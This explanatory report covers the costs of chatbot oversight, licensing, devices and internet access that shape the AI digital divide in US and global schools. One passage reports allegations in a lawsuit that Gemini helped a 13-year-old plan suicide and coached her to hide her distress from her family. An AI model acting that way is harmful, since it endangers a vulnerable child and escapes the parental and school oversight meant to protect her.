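# The digital divide in AI-enabled teaching: what it costs schools and colleges to use chatbots safely

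## Chatbots in teaching, school funding and the digital divide

The digital divide is the gap between people who have digital technology and can use it well and people who lack the access or the skill. Researchers took up the phrase in the late 1990s, as computers and the internet spread. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also applied it to chatbots, which are conversational programs built on a large language model. Teachers now use chatbots to plan lessons and draft letters to parents, students use them for homework, and several companies offer schools free versions. A school that accepts a free chatbot still needs working devices, a network and oversight. Oversight is the work people do to keep a chatbot safe and useful, which includes checking the product beforehand, writing rules, training teachers, supervising use, and responding when something goes wrong.

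In most of the United States, school districts, the local bodies that run public schools, buy chatbots for their schools. Even a free chatbot takes staff time to set up. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teachers* lists the steps for one free offer: an administrator proves that the district owns its email domain, connects the staff directory, starts with a small pilot group, keeps student accounts out, and uses a test account to check that people without permission cannot get in by another path. Somebody also has to read the privacy agreement and decide which student information teachers may enter. If this work took forty staff hours in both a rural district with 800 students, most of them poor, and a city district with 80,000, it would come to three minutes per student in the rural district and under two seconds in the city. The city's set-up will take longer because its systems are more complicated,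 but hardly a hundred times longer. Economists call a cost that stays about the same however many students a district serves a fixed cost.

The help vendors offer varies with the customer. In August 2026 OpenAI announced free access and hands-on training for 55 more school systems, which together have over 100,000 staff, an average of about 1,800 each. *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (OpenAI, 2026) lists them all. The group includes four of the country's twenty largest districts and a few tiny ones, such as Pocantico Hills in New York State. Khan Academy, the nonprofit behind the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo, has a self-serve version for schools and districts with fewer than 1,000 students. This version simplifies set-up, but someone on the district's staff still has to do it.

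Gonzalez, in *What Happens When AI Outruns Title I Schools?*, describes the work of preparing for AI from inside a high school near Chicago that receives federal money because many of its students come from low-income families. Teachers and administrators there reported little or no use of AI in a recent survey. The district's AI committee has drawn up a seven-step plan that runs from a needs assessment through written principles and guidelines to training and regular review. Every step takes staff time, regardless of the chatbot's price.

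### The three levels of the divide

The digital divide first meant unequal access to hardware and internet connections, which researchers call the first level of the divide. *Digital inequalities in the sharing economy* summarizes Jan van Dijk's chronology, in which research on this physical access dominated from 1995 to 2003. Fewer than 10 percent of people in technologically advanced countries now lack basic internet access, but the gap persists in schools. A student with a broken laptop or no connection at home cannot use the AI tutor that her classmates use in the evening. Gonzalez's students often lack fast internet and working Chromebooks, the cheap laptops that many American schools hand out. In *Students Are Experiencing AI in Very Different Ways*, Vilcarino (2026) interviewed an Indiana teacher who assigns no homework that requires AI, to avoid penalizing anyone.

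The second level of the digital divide concerns skill and support among people who already have access. Eszter Hargittai named it in *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2001), arguing that a yes-or-no measure of internet use would explain less and less as more people went online. She asked randomly chosen internet users from a New Jersey county to find various kinds of information online, using a familiar browser, and recorded their screens. The first sixty or so participants differed widely in how long their searches took.

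A gap of this kind opens when two schools have the same chatbot accounts but only one has trained its teachers. The research organization RAND found that 67 percent of low-poverty districts had provided training on AI by fall 2024, against 39 percent of high-poverty ones, according to K-12 Dive, a trade news site. Those figures are two years old, but RAND projected from districts' plans that the gap would not close soon. A Gallup survey of more than 2,000 teachers in early 2026 found that those in higher-needs schools were still less likely to receive guidance on AI, and a survey of principals by the economists Campos and Singleton is consistent with these findings. Students' skill can also differ within a single institution. Zhang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Divide in Undergraduate Education*, surveyed 301 students at Nanjing University, where AI courses are part of the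 undergraduate curriculum, and found that students in the most science-heavy departments scored higher on AI literacy than those in the humanities and social sciences. The scores come from a questionnaire, so confidence may account for some of the difference.

The third level of the digital divide is the difference in how much people benefit from technology. In *The third-level digital divide*, van Deursen and Helsper (2015) asked a representative sample of the Dutch population what they had gained from being online. People of higher social status gained more in several important areas of life because of what they achieved with the internet, not how much they used it. The equivalent for a chatbot would be two students who spend an hour with the same tutor, after which only one can solve the next problem alone. Khan Academy officials said that many students with Khanmigo, its AI tutor, either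 leave it unused at home or do not know how to use it, according to WSB-TV.

Each level of the digital divide affects the next. People with daily internet access are more likely to learn how to find information and judge its quality, according to research reviewed in *Digital inequality, faculty communication, and remote learning experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic*, and skill in turn affects what people get out of the technology. In a study of Italian-speaking adults, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), productive use of chatbots was concentrated among people with training and greater skills, who also tended to be better off. The study did not measure outcomes, so the link from better use to greater benefit is an inference. Earlier studies of the internet found that advantaged people spent more of their time on email and news, and disadvantaged people more on social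 media and entertainment. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) leaves open whether AI use will split the same way.

### Three ways chatbots enter teaching

Students often use chatbots for school through personal accounts. Many districts have no policy on which tools students may use, and in a late 2025 survey cited by Vilcarino, 73 percent of educators reported no districtwide AI initiative. Teachers and students then turn to general products such as ChatGPT and Claude, subject to the companies' age limits. Schools can't see or control these conversations. Parents have slightly more control over ChatGPT, but only if they link accounts with their teenager. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, they can then set quiet hours and switch features off, but they cannot read the chats. OpenAI alerts them only in limited cases, chiefly when its reviewers see signs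 of serious self-harm, and either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time.

The second route is a workspace for teachers only, such as ChatGPT for Teachers or Claude for Teachers, both free to verified American educators until mid-2028. The risk is that teachers may type or upload student data, such as a class list with grades. Authorized OpenAI staff and contractors can open stored conversations for engineering support, legal compliance or abuse reviews. District administrators manage who belongs to the workspace and what each role may do. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* describes two forms of account. A teacher who signs up individually accepts the terms personally, and should leave out identifiable student information unless the school or district has authorized its use. In an account that the district owns, the district's chief administrator can switch on a tool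 for reading or deleting any member's chats, and teachers may enter only the student data that district policy allows. *Claude for Teachers Is Free for a Year but I Have Questions*, from TCEA, a Texas association for educational technology, warns teachers that a free sign-up does not amount to district approval.

A school can also supply a chatbot that students talk to directly. This option lets staff see the most of students' conversations but also gives them the most work. Teachers can open a student's complete Khanmigo transcripts from the class roster, according to Khan Academy's *How do I view my students' Khanmigo chat history?*. When the software flags a chat as unsafe, it alerts the teacher who set the assignment or, if the student was working independently, the main teachers of all the student's synced classes. Administrators receive an email only about the more severe cases, and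 only if the district has opted in. Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* states that alerts to teachers look the same however serious the problem is, so a teacher has to open each one to judge its severity.

Google's Gemini, which the company opened to school accounts of all ages in June 2025, gives administrators more control. They choose which groups of students have it, and students under 18 get stricter content rules (Google, *The Gemini app is now available to all education users*, 2025). They can search students' prompts and the replies through Vault, Google's archive tool, which Google extended to Gemini in every education edition (Google, 2025). These searches happen after the fact, and only if someone decides to look. Administrators also decide whether students may delete conversations or hold temporary ones that leave no record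 (Google, *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*). If the school has set Vault to keep a conversation, deleting it only hides it from the student (Google, 2026).

A chatbot may also reach students on school equipment without anyone at the school choosing it. In early November 2026 the family of a 13-year-old girl sued Google over conversations on her school-issued Chromebook. Her lawyers say in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that she never went looking for Gemini. They say it appeared one day in Google search as a feature called AI Mode, and that within about three months she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. No court has yet tested these allegations. *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, calls it the first known case accusing Google of negligence over AI built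 into Chromebooks.

### The harms that oversight should catch

Chatbots give wrong answers in fluent prose. Khan Academy runs a separate program behind Khanmigo to verify its math and tracks the error rate in every product test. Adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a bot tells them, according to a 2025 American Psychological Association advisory reported by Education Week (2025). Dependence takes longer to show. A student who is given the solution may finish the homework but be unable to do the next problem alone. Khan Academy therefore also counts how often Khanmigo gives the answer away, and it halved that number by limiting the math program to the steps a student had already done. Student data can leak or be used to train a later model, and teachers often have no way of knowing whether this happens, as Sparks (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy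 Protections for AI*. A chatbot can also give harmful advice, and adults can miss the signs of a crisis. The suit against Google alleges that Gemini helped the girl plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family, with no alert to the school or her parents. Bias is the hardest of these harms for a classroom teacher to spot. If a chatbot gives less thorough explanations to students who write in a dialect or a second language, each conversation may look acceptable, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares many of them.

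### Where the money for schools comes from

American public schools get a little under half of their money from local taxes, mostly on property, and a similar share from state budgets. The federal government supplied about 8 percent before the pandemic. A district with little valuable property raises less from the same tax rate, and state aid makes up for this much more in some states than in others. Staff pay takes most of the budget everywhere, which leaves a small part for technology and the people who manage it.

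Title I is the largest federal program for schools, at roughly $18 billion a year. The government distributes the money by a formula based on the number of children from low-income families, and districts pass it on to the schools with the largest share of these children. Schools may spend it on teachers, tutoring or training, but by law it must add to state and local money, not replace it. A school could therefore use Title I to pay for part of the oversight of a chatbot, but this would leave less for reading specialists and classroom aides.

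E-Rate, a narrower program, gives schools and libraries discounts of 20 to 90 percent on internet connections and on the wiring and equipment that distribute them within buildings. The poorest communities get the largest discounts. Telecommunications companies fund the program through a federal charge that they generally pass on to customers. E-Rate does not cover students' laptops, chatbot subscriptions or staff to read flagged conversations.

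Pandemic aid was far more flexible. Congress provided about $190 billion through the Elementary and Secondary School Emergency Relief fund (ESSER) in 2020 and 2021, and many districts used some of it to buy laptops and hire technical staff. They had to commit the last of the money by the end of September 2024, nearly nine months before Google opened Gemini to students of all ages. Laptops bought in the first rounds are now five or six years old, so districts face the cost of replacing them at about the same time as they take on the work of overseeing chatbots.

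Public universities rely mainly on state funding and tuition, and receive neither Title I nor E-Rate money. They usually have their own technology and legal offices, although these may have few staff at community colleges. In low-income countries, governments typically spend less than $100 a year on each school-age child, compared with more than $15,000 per student in American public schools, and families and foreign donors cover much of the remaining cost.

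## What the chatbots cost and who gets them free

A chatbot license is a small item in an American school budget. Khan Academy's *Find the best plans for your schools* lists Khanmigo at $10 per student a year for small districts, less than 0.1% of what American public schools spend on each student. But the money has to come from the small part of the budget left after salaries. Prices also vary enormously between buyers, and some users pay nothing.

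### What a license pays for

A paid license covers use of the model, limits on what the company may do with the data, administrator controls, and some help with setup. ChatGPT has a limited free version, and individuals can pay $20 a month for more features. LAist, a Los Angeles public radio newsroom, reports in *Inside Cal State's big $17 million bet on ChatGPT for all* that ChatGPT Edu, the university version, has higher message limits than the free one, and that OpenAI promises not to train its models on what students and staff type into it.

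Some contracts price access and use separately. In December 2026 OpenAI dropped the monthly fee per user for eligible California state and local agencies and halved its usage charge, according to its announcement, *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*. An agency will therefore pay very little if its staff rarely log in, but will still be billed if they run long tasks.

Every chatbot reply costs money because it takes computing. Companies that sell access to models bill by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. A vendor's computing cost per student is therefore the number of tokens the student uses times the price per token. Students use more tokens than most people would guess because the model rereads the whole conversation before each reply.

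In a tutoring session of fifteen exchanges, a student might write about 50 tokens each time and the chatbot 150. Before each answer, the model rereads the conversation so far, along with about 1,000 tokens of standing instructions from the vendor. By the last exchange it is reading almost 4,000 tokens to write 150. Over the whole session it reads 36,750 tokens and writes 2,250. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the session costs just under 5 cents, and a hundred sessions a year cost $4.80. A session twice as long would cost nearly three times as much. Model companies often discount text that the model has already read, which would lower the bill, but models that reason at length before answering write many more tokens, which would raise it.

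An early Khan Academy contract, for 400 eighth-graders and 10 teachers, limited each user to 40,000 tokens a day, about one session of the kind just described. The whole group shared 553 million tokens a year, enough for each person to have roughly one such session per school week. The school paid $24,720 for Khanmigo, or about $45 per million tokens, compared with a little over $1 per million in the example above, although the school's fee also covered training and support.

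The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about thirteenfold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75 percent fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. At the thirteenfold rate, chatbot use that costs $4.80 per student this year would cost 37 cents next year. However, vendors rarely keep the same model for long and tend to move to stronger ones that cost more to run, and the people who provide training and support do not get cheaper.

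### How Khanmigo's price fell

Khanmigo's price has come down with the cost of computing, but much more slowly. Khan Academy cut its district price from $60 per student to $35 in November 2023, when about 28,000 students and teachers were trying the product. It credited engineering work that had reduced its computing costs, according to Kelly's *Khan Academy Cuts District Price of Khanmigo AI Teaching Assistant*. By the 2025–26 school year the price was $10. The full drop was from $70 to $10, because the eighth-grade contract charged $10 per student for the Khan Academy platform on top of the $60 for Khanmigo, and the current $10 covers both. That sevenfold drop over about three years is still far slower than Epoch AI's rate. Khan Academy may have moved to better models, and staff and support probably make up much of what districts now pay for.

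Two California districts of very different sizes paid the same rate for Khan Academy in 2025–26, according to Starbridge, which tracks public contracts. Garden Grove paid $117,490 for 11,749 students and Calistoga paid $2,500 for 250, or $10 per student in each case. Khan Academy publishes no price for districts that buy more than 1,000 licenses, so the largest buyers may be able to negotiate a lower rate.

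Khan Academy's two current editions have the same lessons, tutor and extra flags for unsafe chats, but large buyers get more service. Districts with more than 1,000 licenses get live training tailored to their needs, a team that helps with the rollout, and software that automatically copies class lists from school records. Smaller buyers get training videos and advice by email, and their teachers set up each class by hand, according to Khan Academy. These buyers pay by credit card. They must also accept the terms of service as written, which Khan Academy attributes to its limited staff. A small district cannot get stricter privacy terms this way.

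The small-district edition also leaves out Learning Paths, which chooses practice exercises based on a student's scores on the MAP Growth test. Calistoga's $2,500 purchase included it. A district of Calistoga's size may therefore now get less for the same money, and the missing services are among those a tiny central office would find hardest to provide itself.

Donors can lower the price. Oklahoma districts that belong to the Oklahoma Public School Resource Center, a membership organization, pay $2 per student for 2026–27, and other districts in the state pay $5. Local donors cover most of the cost, according to Khan Academy's *Oklahoma Districts Invited to Join a Reimagined, AI-Powered Learning Experience*. A member district with 800 students would pay $1,600 instead of $8,000. Khan Academy has set these rates for one school year, so a district that builds its math lessons around the tutor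 depends on the donors giving again.

### What universities pay

Large universities negotiate price as well as service. California State University (CSU), the country's largest public four-year system, first bought ChatGPT Edu in 2025 and renewed in 2026 for three years at $13 million a year. The new contract allows for 675,000 users and lets students keep their accounts for up to a year after they graduate. CSU can cancel each year with advance notice, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. The university's *CSU AI FAQ* lists the price as $1.60 per user without giving a period, but $13 million a year spread over 675,000 users comes to about $1.60 each per month.

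The University of California (UC), a separate and more research-oriented system, announced its own deal with OpenAI in November 2026. It pays $1.2 million for one year from December 1, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (Faisal, 2026) gives fuller terms, though Faisal writes for a Pakistani technology site and draws on other outlets' reporting. By his account, the deal covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff, but the fee buys only the basic models. The advanced models require paid credits, which UC gets at a 20 percent discount. Before this deal, each campus bought its own licenses. The staff license at UC Davis cost $144 a year, down from $240, according to UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New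 Terms*.

| Contract with OpenAI | People covered | Total price | Price per person, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSU, January–June 2025 | 40,000 | $1.9 million for six months | $95 |
| CSU, July 2025–June 2026 | 500,000 | $15 million | $30 |
| CSU, from July 2026 | up to 675,000 | $13 million a year | $19 |
| UC Davis, before the UC-wide deal | staff who request a license | varies | $144 |
| UC, December 2026–December 2027 | about 565,000 | $1.2 million | $2 |

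The price per person depends on who is counted. CSU has about 533,000 students and employees, according to an EdSource report republished by Local News Matters, so it pays about $24 for each of them. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that only about 47 percent have activated their accounts since the first contract, which raises the cost to about $52 per activated account. That cost was about twice as high in September 2025, when *Chatting it up with high priced bots*, an investigation by the student newspaper The Orion, counted just over 140,000 activated accounts under the $15 million contract. The cost per regular user is higher than $52, because a student who logged in once and never returned counts as activated.

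CSU pays for its whole population, whether or not people log in. At UC Davis, a department requests a license for a particular employee and pays for it from its own budget, so it seldom pays for accounts that nobody wants. The Davis license, which was not available to students, gave unlimited use of the basic models, plus three generated images and five long research reports a day. It also included 100 credits a week for advanced models or further use. A Davis license costs six times what CSU pays per person, but less than three times what CSU pays per activated account. The credits may account for some of the remaining difference.

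LAist obtained contracts from universities around the country in 2025 and found that CSU paid far less per student than the others. CSU officials attribute their price to economies of scale. UMass Lowell, with more than 17,000 students, told LAist that it had no plans to license ChatGPT for everyone.

The number of users can't fully explain OpenAI's low price, because the next-cheapest provider offered the same university $8 per user a month, five times as much. For 675,000 people, that would have come to about $65 million a year. The two bids may not have covered the same service, but the size of the gap suggests that OpenAI set its price to win a very large group of future users, and the price may not reflect what the service costs to run. The university could not count on getting the same rate from another provider.

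### Free accounts, for teachers and for students

ChatGPT for Teachers is free through June 2028. After that, OpenAI may start charging, but it promises advance notice and aims to keep the plan affordable. When Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July 2026, it offered one free year to teachers who signed up by the end of June 2027. In November, it extended the program to July 30, 2028.

School districts that sign up for a central Claude account by June 30, 2027 get a full year free, according to Anthropic's August announcement, *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026). For a district that joined in September 2026, the free year would end in September 2027, ten months before free access ends for teachers who signed up on their own. Teachers may not be able to choose the later date, since the district account absorbs accounts that they verified with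 a district email address. Anthropic may well extend this offer too, but a district planning its 2027–28 budget would be unwise to assume so.

Neither product includes student accounts. OpenAI limits each workspace to verified educators in one district, and Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. The main free general chatbots that a district can give its students are Google's Gemini, which students of any age can use, and Microsoft's Copilot, which the company opened to students aged 13 and over in 2025. Many districts will take whichever comes with the email and document software they already use.

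In *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (Langreo, 2026), Drew Bent, who leads Anthropic's education work, says his team "doesn't have revenue goals" and hopes to keep the product free. The company argues that good teaching practices, such as small-group instruction, take more time than teachers have, especially in schools with few resources. It also considers the evidence on AI tools for teachers more encouraging than the evidence on tools for students, which gives it a reason besides the age limit to start with teachers.

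Critics doubt both the value of the product and the way Anthropic offers it. Dylan Kane, who teaches middle school math in Colorado, thinks chatbots help skilled teachers a little but could keep newer ones from developing their own skills. He had not tried Claude for Teachers when he said this. Mark Racine, a former technology leader for the Boston schools, welcomed the competition but objected that Anthropic had gone straight to teachers and skipped the district officials who vet new tools. Bent replied that a district version was coming, and Anthropic released it six weeks later. It resolves part of Racine's objection, but only in districts that have someone to set it up. In other districts, teachers can still sign up on their own.

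### Whether free chatbots remove the divide

The case for free access is strongest where people would otherwise buy their own subscriptions. Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, told LAist that richer campuses had begun to sign their own deals and that only students and staff who could afford a subscription had one. UC officials make a similar argument. An individual plan at $20 a month costs $240 a year, about ten times what CSU pays per person. Free teacher accounts also reduce this gap between schools. ChatGPT for Teachers includes OpenAI's flagship model, so teachers in the country's poorest and richest districts can use the same one.

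Providing university accounts may not be enough to change what students do. In CSU's 2025 survey, 84 percent of student respondents said they used ChatGPT, yet fewer than half of CSU's students and staff have activated their university accounts. Students who cared about AI may have been more likely to answer the survey, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many were using personal accounts, which the university's privacy terms don't cover.

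CSU faced $144 million in budget cuts when it renewed its contract, which costs about 9 percent of that amount each year. Martha Kenney, a professor at San Francisco State, argued that a general chatbot is a poor fit for work that depends on reliable evidence and cited sources, and that the university could not justify the expense at such a time. When the first contract drew similar complaints, CSU officials replied that the money came from one-time funds in the system's central office, not from campus budgets. A three-year renewal is harder to describe as a one-time cost. CSU spent nearly $17 million on the first contract, more than five times the $3 million it awarded to professors for projects on teaching with AI.

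Free schoolteacher accounts have an end date, and a small district has little power over the price that follows. A district with 800 students might employ 50 teachers. If OpenAI charged it the $144 per user that UC Davis paid, the bill would be $7,200 a year, almost as much as buying Khanmigo for every student. At CSU's rate of $19, the bill would be under $1,000, but CSU got that rate by buying for hundreds of thousands of users. Neither company has named a price for 2028. Computing costs may have fallen so far by then that the companies see little reason to charge much, but a district can't budget on that possibility.

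Usage limits create a second gap, between people with the same account. Under CSU's first contract, students could send ten messages every five hours to the stronger model and then had to switch to a weaker one, according to Cal State Fullerton's *ChatGPT General FAQ*. A student in the fifteen-exchange session described earlier would have lost the stronger model two-thirds of the way through. The UC deal also gives everybody basic models and reserves advanced ones for those who can buy credits. A laboratory with a research grant can easily buy credits, but a student working two jobs probably can't. Free district accounts with Claude have limits too, and Anthropic doesn't bill for extra use unless an administrator turns billing on. That protects a poor district from a surprise invoice, but its teachers have to stop when they reach the limit.

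Institutions with more money can also buy students a better version of a product that others get free. UCLA gave its students Google's paid Workspace for Education Plus plan in September 2026, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA expands student AI tool access, prompting responsible use, learning concerns* (2026). The plan puts Gemini inside the programs where students write their papers and allows more use of Google's AI research notebook. Colleges on the free edition still have Gemini, so the divide is now in quality and convenience.

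Lock-in is the difficulty of leaving a product once people have built their work around it. CSU officials listed continuity as their second reason for staying with OpenAI, after data privacy, because students and staff would have had to start again with a new service. Khan Academy told districts that it would disconnect their automatic class lists and administrative tools if they had not renewed by July 17, 2026. Districts that didn't renew would also lose their reports, but individual teachers and students could still use the lessons free. Teachers with free accounts can now build shared projects, small websites and repeated tasks inside ChatGPT or Claude, and each of these makes it harder to leave if the company starts charging.

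Several things weaken vendors' hold on schools and colleges. CSU can leave each year, and UC kept the right to use other suppliers. Anthropic publishes the teaching instructions it wrote for Claude, so other developers can adapt them, and its training course for teachers applies to any chatbot. The products may also be close substitutes. Benjamin Riley, who runs the think tank Cognitive Resonance, tried Claude's ready-made lesson planner and thought it looked no different from what OpenAI and Google offer. If he is right, a teacher who lost one could switch to another in an afternoon. Moving a whole district would take longer, because someone would have to check the new vendor's privacy terms and set up the accounts again.

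California's community colleges and UC are discussing wider use of alternatives to AI vendors' products, including systems that run in universities' own data centers, to save money and avoid data security risks, according to LAist's *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). A large system could spread the cost of the machines and engineers over hundreds of thousands of students, but a single small college would have to pay all of it.

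## Devices, electricity and internet access

When a student types a question into a chatbot on a school laptop, the laptop sends it over Wi-Fi to an access point, usually on the classroom ceiling. The question then travels through the school's wiring, a router and a content filter, and over an internet provider's network to a data center, where the model writes a reply that comes back the same way. A free chatbot removes only the cost of the data center. Most districts buy the laptops themselves, and the federal E-Rate program helps pay for the network and internet service.

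The Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that take E-Rate money for internet access to run a filter and monitor what minors do online, according to *Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026), a notice from the Federal Communications Commission, which runs E-Rate. The filter must block obscene images, child pornography and, for minors, other harmful images. The filtering rule does not cover text, so a chatbot could give a student dangerous advice even if the school's filter meets the federal standard.

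Chat text uses very little bandwidth. In the last exchange of the fifteen-exchange tutoring session described earlier, the laptop sends about 200 characters and receives about 650, because the rest of the conversation is already on the vendor's servers. The chat's web page is thousands of times larger. If thirty students each load a 3-megabyte page at the start of a lesson, a 10-megabit line takes over a minute to deliver it to all of them. A school with a slow connection can tolerate that delay, but one whose connection keeps dropping can't plan a lesson around a chatbot.

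### Laptops in American schools

In the 2024–25 school year, 88 percent of American public schools gave every student a laptop or tablet, according to IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education. The same survey found that 77 percent had high-speed internet for students in all their buildings and grounds, The Highland County Press reported. The share of middle and high schools with a device for every student rose from about two-thirds in 2020 to about nine in ten by 2026, according to K-12 Dive.

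The pandemic aid that paid for many of these laptops has run out. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of school technology leaders, found that 39 percent of districts considered their device budgets at risk for this reason. EdNC's *School districts struggle to replace student digital devices due to funding* (2026) reports that all 115 of North Carolina's traditional districts now have one device per student, up from 16 districts before the aid, but 88 have no dedicated money for replacements. Many of the laptops are already past their expected lifespan.

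The state's education department asked the legislature for $152.6 million in recurring funds to replace the devices over four years. If that is a yearly sum, as "recurring" suggests, it comes to about $128 a year for each of the state's 1.19 million devices, almost thirteen times the $10 that Khanmigo costs a small district.

Schools can often keep an old laptop in classroom use for another year. Sending laptops home is harder because schools need spares to replace the ones that break. Some North Carolina schools have limited or stopped take-home use for this reason, and 56 percent of the state's devices have to stay on campus. About 4 percent of families who answered a state survey said their child had no device at home.

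### Internet at home

Home internet access in the United States varies with income and, to a lesser extent, with location. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 57 percent of adults in households earning less than $30,000 had a broadband subscription, compared with 95 percent of those in households earning $100,000 or more. The rate was 73 percent in rural areas and 86 percent in suburbs. Many people without broadband use a phone with a data plan, which is enough for a short chat but awkward for writing an essay.

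School districts often don't know which students lack adequate internet at home. A quarter of the technology leaders who answered CoSN's survey could not say how many of their students lacked broadband at home, and 30 percent could not say how many had a connection too slow for video calls. In North Carolina, 93 percent of responding families reported consistent and adequate internet, but families without it may have been less likely to answer. A state board member from the rural northwest said a third of his county has no service.

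For *Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality?*, Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 teachers, ten each in the United States, South Africa and Taiwan. A teacher at an urban American high school said that every student had a Chromebook but some had no internet at home. The district had connected those students during the pandemic, but some lost access again when schools reopened. Another American teacher said that students from low-income families often couldn't use a keyboard or search the web because they had no computer at home to practice on.

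A school can lend students a hotspot, a small device that turns a mobile signal into Wi-Fi. Talladega County in rural Alabama had to give hotspots to about 10 percent of its students during the pandemic, and it relies on the free version of Gemini because it can't afford to buy a chatbot, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Education Representatives Warn of Obstacles on Teaching and AI* (2025). CoSN found that the share of districts that lend hotspots fell from 58 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026, while the share that offer no help with internet outside school rose from 26 to 41 percent. The Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal discount on home internet for low-income families, ended in June 2024.

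### Changes to E-Rate

E-Rate was about to fill part of this gap. In July 2024 the FCC decided that the program could pay for hotspots that students use off campus, on the grounds that schoolwork now extends beyond the building. By law, E-Rate discounts are for "educational purposes," but the law also refers to access for classrooms and libraries, and opponents argued that a student's home is neither. In September 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC agreed with them. Its *Addressing the Homework Gap through the E-Rate Program* (2025) canceled the 2024 rules and ordered the program's administrator, which had not yet processed any hotspot requests, to deny all that were pending.

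The FCC also ended support for Wi-Fi on school buses. Schools and libraries had requested $42.6 million for hotspots and $15.3 million for bus Wi-Fi in the 2025 funding year, according to School Bus Fleet. Together, these requests equal 2 or 3 percent of E-Rate's annual spending. Mission Telecom, a nonprofit provider, offered schools funding to keep connections going that year (Langreo, 2025, *After FCC Cuts, This Nonprofit Keeps Schools’ Wi-Fi Connections Alive*).

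Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, argued that bus Wi-Fi gives children internet access without supervision. The objection is partly valid for chatbots, since a student with a hotspot can talk to one late at night, when no teacher is there to read an alert. But students with broadband at home can do the same, so withholding hotspots removes this risk only for students whose families can't pay for internet.

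In June 2026 the FCC opened a review of the whole E-Rate program. It asked whether E-Rate had largely achieved its purpose and should be narrower, perhaps limited to rural areas or places with a single provider, and whether it should do more to limit children's screen time. *Trump's support for AI in schools could be undercut* (Meltzer, 2026) notes the tension between the review and the administration's promotion of AI in schools. The public could comment until October 13, and the review was still open in mid-November, when schools and libraries were still defending the program, according to *Pallone Joins Senate Dems in Opposition to E-Rate Cuts* (Neenan, 2026).

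The FCC argues that nearly all schools are now online, compared with 14 percent of schools and libraries when Congress created the E-Rate program in 1996. School officials reply that internet service is a monthly bill, and that districts would have to cut staff to pay it. The Alaska Gateway district, which has just under 400 students in six schools and one available provider, spends more than half a million dollars a year on internet access, or over $1,250 per student, according to NPR's *No internet, no screen time?* (2026). With E-Rate's top discount of 90 percent, a district would pay $50,000 of a $500,000 bill.

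Aldine, a large district in the Houston area where most students come from low-income families, received $11 million from E-Rate over five years, according to *Schools, libraries sound alarm over potential changes to federal internet program* (Sequeira, 2026). If the FCC limited support to rural areas, Alaska Gateway would probably keep its discount and Aldine would lose about $2.2 million a year. The FCC may not have the power to abolish E-Rate, because Congress wrote it into law. An American Library Association official worries that the agency could instead add so many rules that schools stop applying.

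### Schools in low-income countries

In 2024, 27 percent of people in low-income countries used the internet, compared with 37 percent in Africa as a whole and 67 percent worldwide, according to figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). UNESCO reported in 2023 that 40 percent of the world's primary schools, half of lower secondary schools and 65 percent of upper secondary schools had internet connections. About a quarter of primary schools had no electricity, most of them in poor countries.

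A connected school may still lose power or internet for hours at a time. One South African teacher told Xiao and colleagues that power lines often break in winter, cutting off electricity and internet across whole areas. Outages forced the researchers to cancel or reschedule six interviews in the country. They had recruited the South African teachers through an online survey platform, so most other teachers there probably have worse connections.

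The same teachers said they make the effort to use chatbots because some of their students have few or no textbooks, and a chatbot gives those students explanations and practice questions they would otherwise go without. A teacher in a rural school said that students remembered the assignments they had done with AI and wrote better exam answers, though nobody measured the difference.

Students in poor countries were already using chatbots for schoolwork in 2024. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* classified 686,722 conversations that people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Copilot between April and September of that year. Schoolwork was the most common main use in two-thirds of the countries. Its share was higher in poorer countries, while leisure use was higher in richer ones, the reverse of the pattern in earlier studies of internet use. The difference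 may arise only because students were the first to try chatbots in poor countries, and the study covers only people who returned to Copilot at least five times.

### Languages and disabilities

People in Asia and Africa used English with Copilot more often than the number of English speakers in their countries would suggest. The study compared how often people used each language with fifteen models' scores in that language on a multiple-choice test. Use of languages other than English stayed low until the score reached about 65 percent, then rose with the score. Scores averaged 65 percent for the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58 percent for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41 percent for five African languages. Copilot users hardly ever wrote in African languages. Newer models do better in many languages, so the gap is probably smaller now, but a student who has to ask in her second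 or third language still has more trouble judging the answer.

A chatbot can also use the wrong regional variety of a major language. Taiwanese teachers told Xiao and colleagues that chatbots often used mainland Chinese words, such as *bo-luo* for pineapple instead of the local *feng-li*. One teacher drew on the mistakes to teach how the two vocabularies differ. A South African teacher asked for a picture of a South African woman and got a white woman. When she asked for a Black woman, she thought the woman in the picture looked like a thief.

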